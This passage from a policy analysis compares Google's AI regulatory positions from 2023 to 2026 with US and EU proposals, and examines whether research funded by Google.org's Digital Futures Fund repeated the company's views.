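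But he gave no specific safeguard against industry control. His case for expertise and speed supports letting the industry help write the standards, but not giving it seats on the board that enforces them. A FARO whose directors were all independent could hire the same experts. Google's proposal does at least include federal supervision, unlike the separate standards authority it was reportedly planning with OpenAI and Anthropic.

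### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The clearest change is that Google now accepts a new institution for frontier AI and some checks before release. In March 2025 Google said that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. Fifteen months later it proposed that developers attest to their safety practices before a launch, with tougher audits to follow. The two positions do not directly contradict each other, since a developer could build a model freely and face the check only when releasing it, but the later one gives an outside body a much larger role.

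Google also moved towards binding rules on some everyday uses of AI. In 2025 it asked the government to encourage voluntary standards for identifying AI-generated content, but in 2026 it wanted Congress to require watermarks, and named its own SynthID as an example. It supported federal rules requiring chatbots to tell children that they are not people, avoid rewards that encourage excessive use, and refer users who mention self-harm to help. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google was pushing for loopholes in such rules at the state level, as technology companies sought wording that would exempt some of their key products.

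Google's position on everyday AI otherwise stayed the same. It still wanted existing agencies and laws to deal with most uses, and regulators to concentrate on outputs. On copyright, it argued throughout that developers should be free to train models on publicly available material. Walker had supported an opt-out for website owners in 2024, but Google did not mention it in the copyright passage of its 2025 filing, where it stressed the burden of negotiating with data owners. Google included the opt-out again in 2026 and also described deals in which it pays for specialised material that is not public.

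### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress has moved away from preemption since Google asked for it. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act in July, and Representative Lori Trahan published a revised version in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

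Google published its June paper before all three, so the paper cannot count as support for any of them. Its contents suggest where Google would agree and disagree with them.

| Proposal | Main mechanism | Comparison with Google's June 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Closest to the early FARO, but with a government regulator |
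| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a model's release | Goes beyond a developer's own attestation |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Furthest from Google's plan |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Google more readily names the workforce bills it supports. PPC Land's *Google backs 14 bipartisan bills to shield US workers* counted 14 such bills in 2026. They include proposals to measure AI's effects on jobs and to train workers, which overlap with the fund's theme of work and the economy.

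### The European Union

Google had advised the United States against writing a general law for AI, but the European Union adopted one, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act has stricter rules for riskier uses, as Google wanted, but it also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. During the negotiations, Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose systems, as Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in June 2023.

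Google made much the same case to the US government in 2025. It argued that whoever controls a step in an AI system's life cycle should be responsible for that step, and that a model's original developer often cannot see how customers use it. Under Google's approach, developers would give customers documentation but would not be responsible for customers' misuse of the model. This division is reasonable when a hospital uses a general chatbot for a purpose its developer warned against. It works less well when the model itself is faulty, because the hospital can neither inspect the training data nor retrain the model.

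In the same filing, Google sought American help against foreign rules. It said that broad disclosure requirements "as contemplated in the EU" would harm security and innovation while doing the public little good. It asked the US government to oppose disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help people defeat a model's safeguards. It also wanted the government to deter other countries from restricting AI development by American companies.

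Google's alternative was "home government" testing, in which a developer would have its most capable models assessed in its own country and other governments would accept the result. The FARO paper includes a similar plan for international recognition. Home government testing would spare companies duplicate tests and help countries that have few AI specialists, but European regulators would rely on an American assessment of Google's models. Gondwe objected that such an assessment might overlook problems that matter more elsewhere, such as poor performance in local languages.

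Google nevertheless agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Walker announced the decision on 30 July 2025, but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, particularly through departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Google had also raised copyright and trade secrets in its filing to the US government four months earlier. It could sign the code without dropping these objections, because the code offered companies a simpler way to show that they were obeying a law already in force.

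### Energy and the fund's new theme

Energy has become more prominent in Google's policy requests and research funding. In March 2025 Google called a possible shortage of new energy supply the "core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term. It cited a projection that AI data centres' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It asked for faster permits, more transmission lines, better links between regional grids, and government help to reduce the risk of investing in new energy technology.

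In April 2026, Google.org added its "innovation and infrastructure" theme, which links energy to national competitiveness. Two months later, Google called for comprehensive federal permitting reform and an "Eisenhower Highway Program" for the electric grid, a reference to the president who began the US interstate highway system. It promised to pay for the energy and infrastructure its data centres need, and supported writing a similar White House pledge into law. It also cited research suggesting that data centres can lower electricity rates by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more use.

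The fund took up energy about a year after Google had made it a leading request to government, and both linked energy to competitiveness. Many others were also worried about power for data centres by 2026, but Google has a direct financial interest in the answers because it needs power, land and permits for its own data centres.

Research on this theme need not favour the company. Economists can test the claim that data centres lower household bills, and the result may depend on who pays for new power lines and whether the expected demand arrives. Gondwe also raised the concern that particular towns and water systems bear much of the burden even where the country as a whole benefits, which national figures can miss. A grantee could study either question under the theme as Google.org has described it.

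## Did the funded research repeat Google's positions?

Most of the publications Google has promoted through the Digital Futures Project agree with the company on broad questions. Some also contain proposals that Google has never made and would probably oppose. The agreement is easier to see than the differences in Google's summaries, which it published in December 2024 on three web pages about economic opportunity, security and governance.

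### How Google summarised the research

On the opportunity page, Google wrote that the research pointed to "common factors" that will determine how AI can improve lives: investment in infrastructure and innovation, preparation of workers for jobs that use AI, and wide access and adoption. These match, in the same order, the three parts of the AI Opportunity Agenda in Google's *An AI Opportunity Agenda for the United States*, a short version for American readers. The original agenda came out in November 2023, and all but one of the dated items on the page are later, so the three headings predate nearly all of the work that Google placed under them. Google also reused the phrase "collaboration and deep engagement" from the fund's launch.

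Infrastructure, skills and adoption are broad enough to cover almost any paper on AI and the economy, so the overlap doesn't mean that grantees wrote what Google wanted. One passage that Google quoted calls for local, state and federal programmes to spread AI research, computing power and jobs more evenly across the United States. Another argues that technology can create new tasks for people as well as automate old ones. Both fit Google's headings, but they are more about who gains from AI and what work remains than about how quickly it spreads.

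In *Envisioning Cyber Futures with A.I.* (2024), from the grantee Aspen Digital, a working group imagined a good future in which defences are more efficient, defenders collaborate better, and AI tools are "accountable and transparent". Google's security page used the first two parts almost word for word, but its third was AI tools that are "more resilient against security threats". This replaced a demand that people could make of AI companies with protection from outsiders, though Google did mention accountability lower down the page, among the protective measures that researchers had identified.

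Google also borrowed wording for its governance page. It wrote there that policymakers must be "proactive in updating these frameworks" as AI changes, closely following the conclusion of R Street Institute's May 2024 paper, *Assessing the Current State of AI-Cybersecurity Governance*. R Street was writing about AI in cybersecurity, while Google applied the advice to AI regulation in general.

Google stretched its sources further on decentralised oversight. The Brookings and Carnegie scholars it quoted were arguing against relying on one global body to govern AI. Google wrote that AI's reach makes it difficult for "a single governing body to have authority over the technology", without limiting the claim to global bodies. The quotations don't support the hub-and-spoke model, in which the United States has no central AI regulator, though a reader could easily think they do. A country could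 have one powerful AI regulator at home and still belong to several international bodies.

### Which publications did the fund pay for?

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper quoted on the governance page, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick thanked the Ford, Hewlett and Packard foundations for financial support and did not mention Google.org. Visitors to the page would naturally assume that the fund had paid for the work quoted there. Google was giving money to Carnegie's technology programme at the time, so it may have helped indirectly, but the acknowledgment is better evidence of who paid for the paper.

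The Brookings quotation also has an uncertain connection to the fund. It comes from *Should the UN govern global AI?*, which Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) wrote as members of a forum on AI cooperation that Brookings and CEPS, the Brussels think tank, had run since 2020. The paper names no particular funder. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) disclosed that Meta and Microsoft gave money to Brookings and that Google was a donor member of CEPS. They did not list Google as a Brookings donor, despite Google.org's large gift in late 2023. They said that no donation had influenced their findings.

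The clearest case of funded work is a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (Tang, Saade and Kelly, 2024), which thanks Google.org for supporting the institute's work on the subject. The main evidence that Google funded the R Street and Aspen papers is its own list of funded research. R Street's article names no funder. Aspen Digital's *Shared Futures* states that only foundations pay for Aspen's cybersecurity groups and that Google.org is among Aspen's philanthropic donors.

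The opportunity page lists a looser mix of material, including a CEPS study of AI at work. The Google and consultancy papers on the page are evidence only of what Google and its consultants think. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) entry is an announcement that a working group on generative AI had started. Neither this page nor the security page lists anything by the Leadership Conference Education Fund, the civil-rights group among the ten first-round grantees. It was one of the grantees most likely to ask for stricter rules on discrimination by algorithms.

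### Agreement on cybersecurity, with an exception

Tang and colleagues reviewed the existing literature, then surveyed and interviewed established companies, start-ups, consultancies and threat researchers, whom they did not name. They asked how these organisations used AI, whether attacks were changing, and what they expected defenders and attackers to do next. They concluded in October 2024 that AI gave defenders a significant advantage in the near term, particularly those who adopted it early and knew their own networks well. They also thought AI had so far made attackers and defenders faster and more thorough without giving either side new abilities.

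Google had made much the same argument eight months earlier in a paper on the "defender's dilemma", the idea that a defender must succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Tang and colleagues quoted Google's paper in their introduction as an example of growing optimism in the industry, and set out to suggest how "the case for optimism can be realized". They also cited a Google Cloud product announcement as evidence that language models improve the tracking of threats.

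They did write at length about attackers, describing how criminals could use AI to search stolen files for valuable information, imitate a victim's colleagues and find weak points in a network. Most of their seven recommendations are practical: encrypting data, adopting physical security keys, keeping people involved in difficult decisions, and taking critical systems off the public internet. They also advised against relying on watermarks alone to identify fake images and recordings, and recommended adding detection by online platforms and records of a file's origin. Google asked Congress in 2026 to require watermarks. A government could follow both pieces of advice, but the institute had less confidence in watermarks.

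R Street's positions were even closer to Google's. It wanted public and private money for security standards that build on NIST's work, and it wanted separate frameworks for different industries. It encouraged developers to follow voluntary good practice. It also warned that there was no agreed way to audit an AI system, a difficulty Google had raised with the US government a year earlier.

Aspen's paper is the exception. Most of its advice is ordinary security practice, such as keeping good logs and checking code that AI has written. But the working group also told organisations that "Saying 'no' is OK", and that they should not build or use a tool with far more foreseeable harms than benefits. It wanted governments to identify AI tools that could cause extreme harm and monitor their use. It also said governments should consider acquiring the intellectual property of a tool with some very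 dangerous uses and licensing it only for safer ones.

That would give a state control over a company's product. Google has proposed nothing like this. Under its plans, developers keep their models and submit to outside checks. The Aspen group's bad future also included AI companies with no clear legal duty to protect their models, and customers who depend on a few large vendors, so that one weakness exposes many organisations at once. Google is one of these large vendors because it is a major supplier of cloud services and AI.

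Google staff were nonetheless close to this work. Yasmin Green, head of Google's Jigsaw unit, co-chaired the working group's parent body, Aspen's US Cybersecurity Group, and three other Google employees were members. The separate list of working-group participants includes people from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the FBI, but none from Google. Aspen Digital's *Our Funders* lists both Google and Google.org and states that Aspen keeps full editorial control, and the proposal on intellectual property is some evidence for that claim.

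The three security projects also shared people. Charley Snyder, Google's head of security policy, belonged to the Aspen group and was an advisory member of the working group behind R Street's papers, according to the R Street Institute. Steve Kelly had taken part in Aspen's working group and co-wrote the IST report, which used Aspen's paper as a source. Agreement among these three grantees is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

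R Street's group also included three congressional aides, all in advisory roles. Google's security policy chief was therefore in a group with people who advise legislators, though none of this is lobbying in the legal sense. The group was part of a programme whose papers Google lists as funded research.

### Agreement and conflict on global governance

In both articles, Kerry and colleagues favoured a network of international bodies over a single authority. They argued that AI changes too quickly and raises too many separate problems for one institution to manage. They thought an American pilot scheme for sharing computing power with researchers could expand internationally, a proposal similar to a request in Google's AI Opportunity Agenda. They also named the Frontier Model Forum, which Google co-founded, as a private body that could investigate new risks and reduce known ones.

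In its *10 policy gold standards for AI leadership*, Google asks governments to adopt international standards so that rules do not fragment. Kerry and colleagues also wanted compatible approaches, but they were more accepting of overlapping efforts than Google was. In 2025 they argued that some duplication was useful because it let governments see which efforts worked. They gave the internet, which has no central governing body, as an example. They acknowledged that its networks had also spread harmful information and had later needed security repairs, and that AI required more involvement from policymakers.

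Klein and Patrick likewise expected many institutions, but partly because they expected a divided world. They warned that having many institutions could leave gaps, duplicate work and let countries choose whichever body suited them. To limit these problems, they wanted governments to negotiate shared principles from the start.

They were also more critical of companies than Google's quotation from their paper suggests. They noted that technology companies do not face the same accountability as governments, and that commercial competition could lead AI developers to sacrifice safety. They called the collection of data from developing countries "inherently extractive", even when it improves the resulting models. They suggested, as one possible remedy, rules based on the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty under which countries share the benefits of their genetic resources. Such rules could let governments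 regulate how foreign technology companies harvest data. This conflicts with Google's position, which has been to argue throughout for freedom to train models on publicly available material. But other foundations paid for the paper, so it is not evidence that the fund tolerates criticism.

| Publication | Who paid | Main recommendation | Google's position | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Google.org, by the authors' account | Use AI in defence under human oversight; don't rely on watermarks alone | AI can favour defenders; Congress should require watermarks | Agree on defence; differ in emphasis on watermarks |
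| R Street Institute | The fund, by Google's account | Pay for security standards; tailor frameworks to industries; train workers | Standards through NIST; regulation by existing agencies | Agree |
| Aspen Digital | The fund, by Google's account | Adopt AI selectively; monitor dangerous tools and consider acquiring their intellectual property | Spread adoption; developers keep their models, with outside checks | Agree on basic security; differ on government power |
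| Armstrong and Shah, MIT | The project, by Google's account | Choose tools that reduce drudgery and help workers learn | Governments should support training and adoption | Do not meet: the advice is for employers |
| Kerry and colleagues | No Google.org grant disclosed | A network of international bodies | Shared international standards | Mostly agree |
| Carnegie Endowment | Ford, Hewlett and Packard foundations | Several institutions with shared principles; possible limits on data harvesting | Freedom to train on publicly available material | Agree on several institutions; differ on data |

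### Why did they agree?

Google may simply have chosen groups that already shared its views. R Street, the best example, had opposed a single AI department before it became a grantee. Kerry and his colleagues had worked on international cooperation for three years before the fund existed. Google could have predicted roughly what both groups would write.

Funding sympathetic groups can affect a debate without changing anyone's mind, because the money lets them publish more. R Street wrote most of the items on Google's security page. But Google did not insist on full agreement. It funded CNAS despite Scharre's call for binding regulation, as well as a civil-rights group and American Compass.

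There is little sign that the money changed what grantees wrote. The views of R Street, and of Kerry and his colleagues, seem to have changed little after September 2023. This comparison is rough because it uses general positions, not the same authors' answers to the same question before and after. It also can't show whether grantees avoided certain subjects. A think tank hoping for a second grant, such as the one CSIS received in 2026, might avoid a subject that would embarrass Google without anyone asking it to.

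Some of the agreement probably reflects opinions that were common at the time. Klein and Patrick, who were funded by other foundations, rejected a single global body within a month of Kerry and his colleagues doing so. The United Nations' advisory group on AI had already raised the possibility of a "network of institutions", and the organisers of the 2025 AI summit in Paris also decided against a single initiative. This explanation is weaker for cybersecurity, where the grantees shared advisers with Google and with one another.

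### What happened at New America

A 2017 dispute shows how a donor might influence a think tank without editing its work. Kenneth Vogel reported in *The New York Times* that New America, a Washington think tank, had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran New America's Open Markets programme, praised the European Union for fining Google €2.4 billion over its shopping service and urged American regulators to act. Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased, and she later told Lynn that his team had to leave.

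Slaughter denied that Google had asked for this and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues. Google also denied any part in the decision. Even if both denials were true, other scholars could see that a team had criticised a major donor and then lost its place. Lynn had attacked Google by name over a central part of its business, which tests a think tank's independence more than a general paper on AI security does. Among the funded publications discussed here, Aspen's warning about dependence on a few vendors comes closest to such criticism, but it names no company.

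Google also funded policy research in Europe long before 2023. Laurie Clarke, Oscar Williams and Katharine Swindells reported in the *New Statesman* in 2021 that it had funded several of the continent's leading technology policy institutes, including the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, which Google helped to establish in 2011. These cases differ from most of the Digital Futures grants because an institute that depends on a company for its existence has more to lose than one that takes a grant for a single project.

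For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, which occurs when industry influence makes regulation serve companies at the public's expense. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting as a way for AI companies to influence policy, 13 mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned the capture of academic research. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often companies succeed. Of these concerns, agenda-setting best fits the Digital Futures Fund, since Google suggested the questions, chose the recipients and decided which findings to put on its pages.

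Google says that the researchers are independent and that it endorses none of their proposals. It has since used their work, mostly in general terms. It cited Armstrong and Shah's findings at its Washington forum in April 2026. That month, Johnson summarized the first grantees' work as research on how AI can help workers and counter cyber threats, and on how to build "innovation-friendly guardrails". Neither her summary nor Google's security page includes Aspen's suggestion that governments consider acquiring the most dangerous AI tools.
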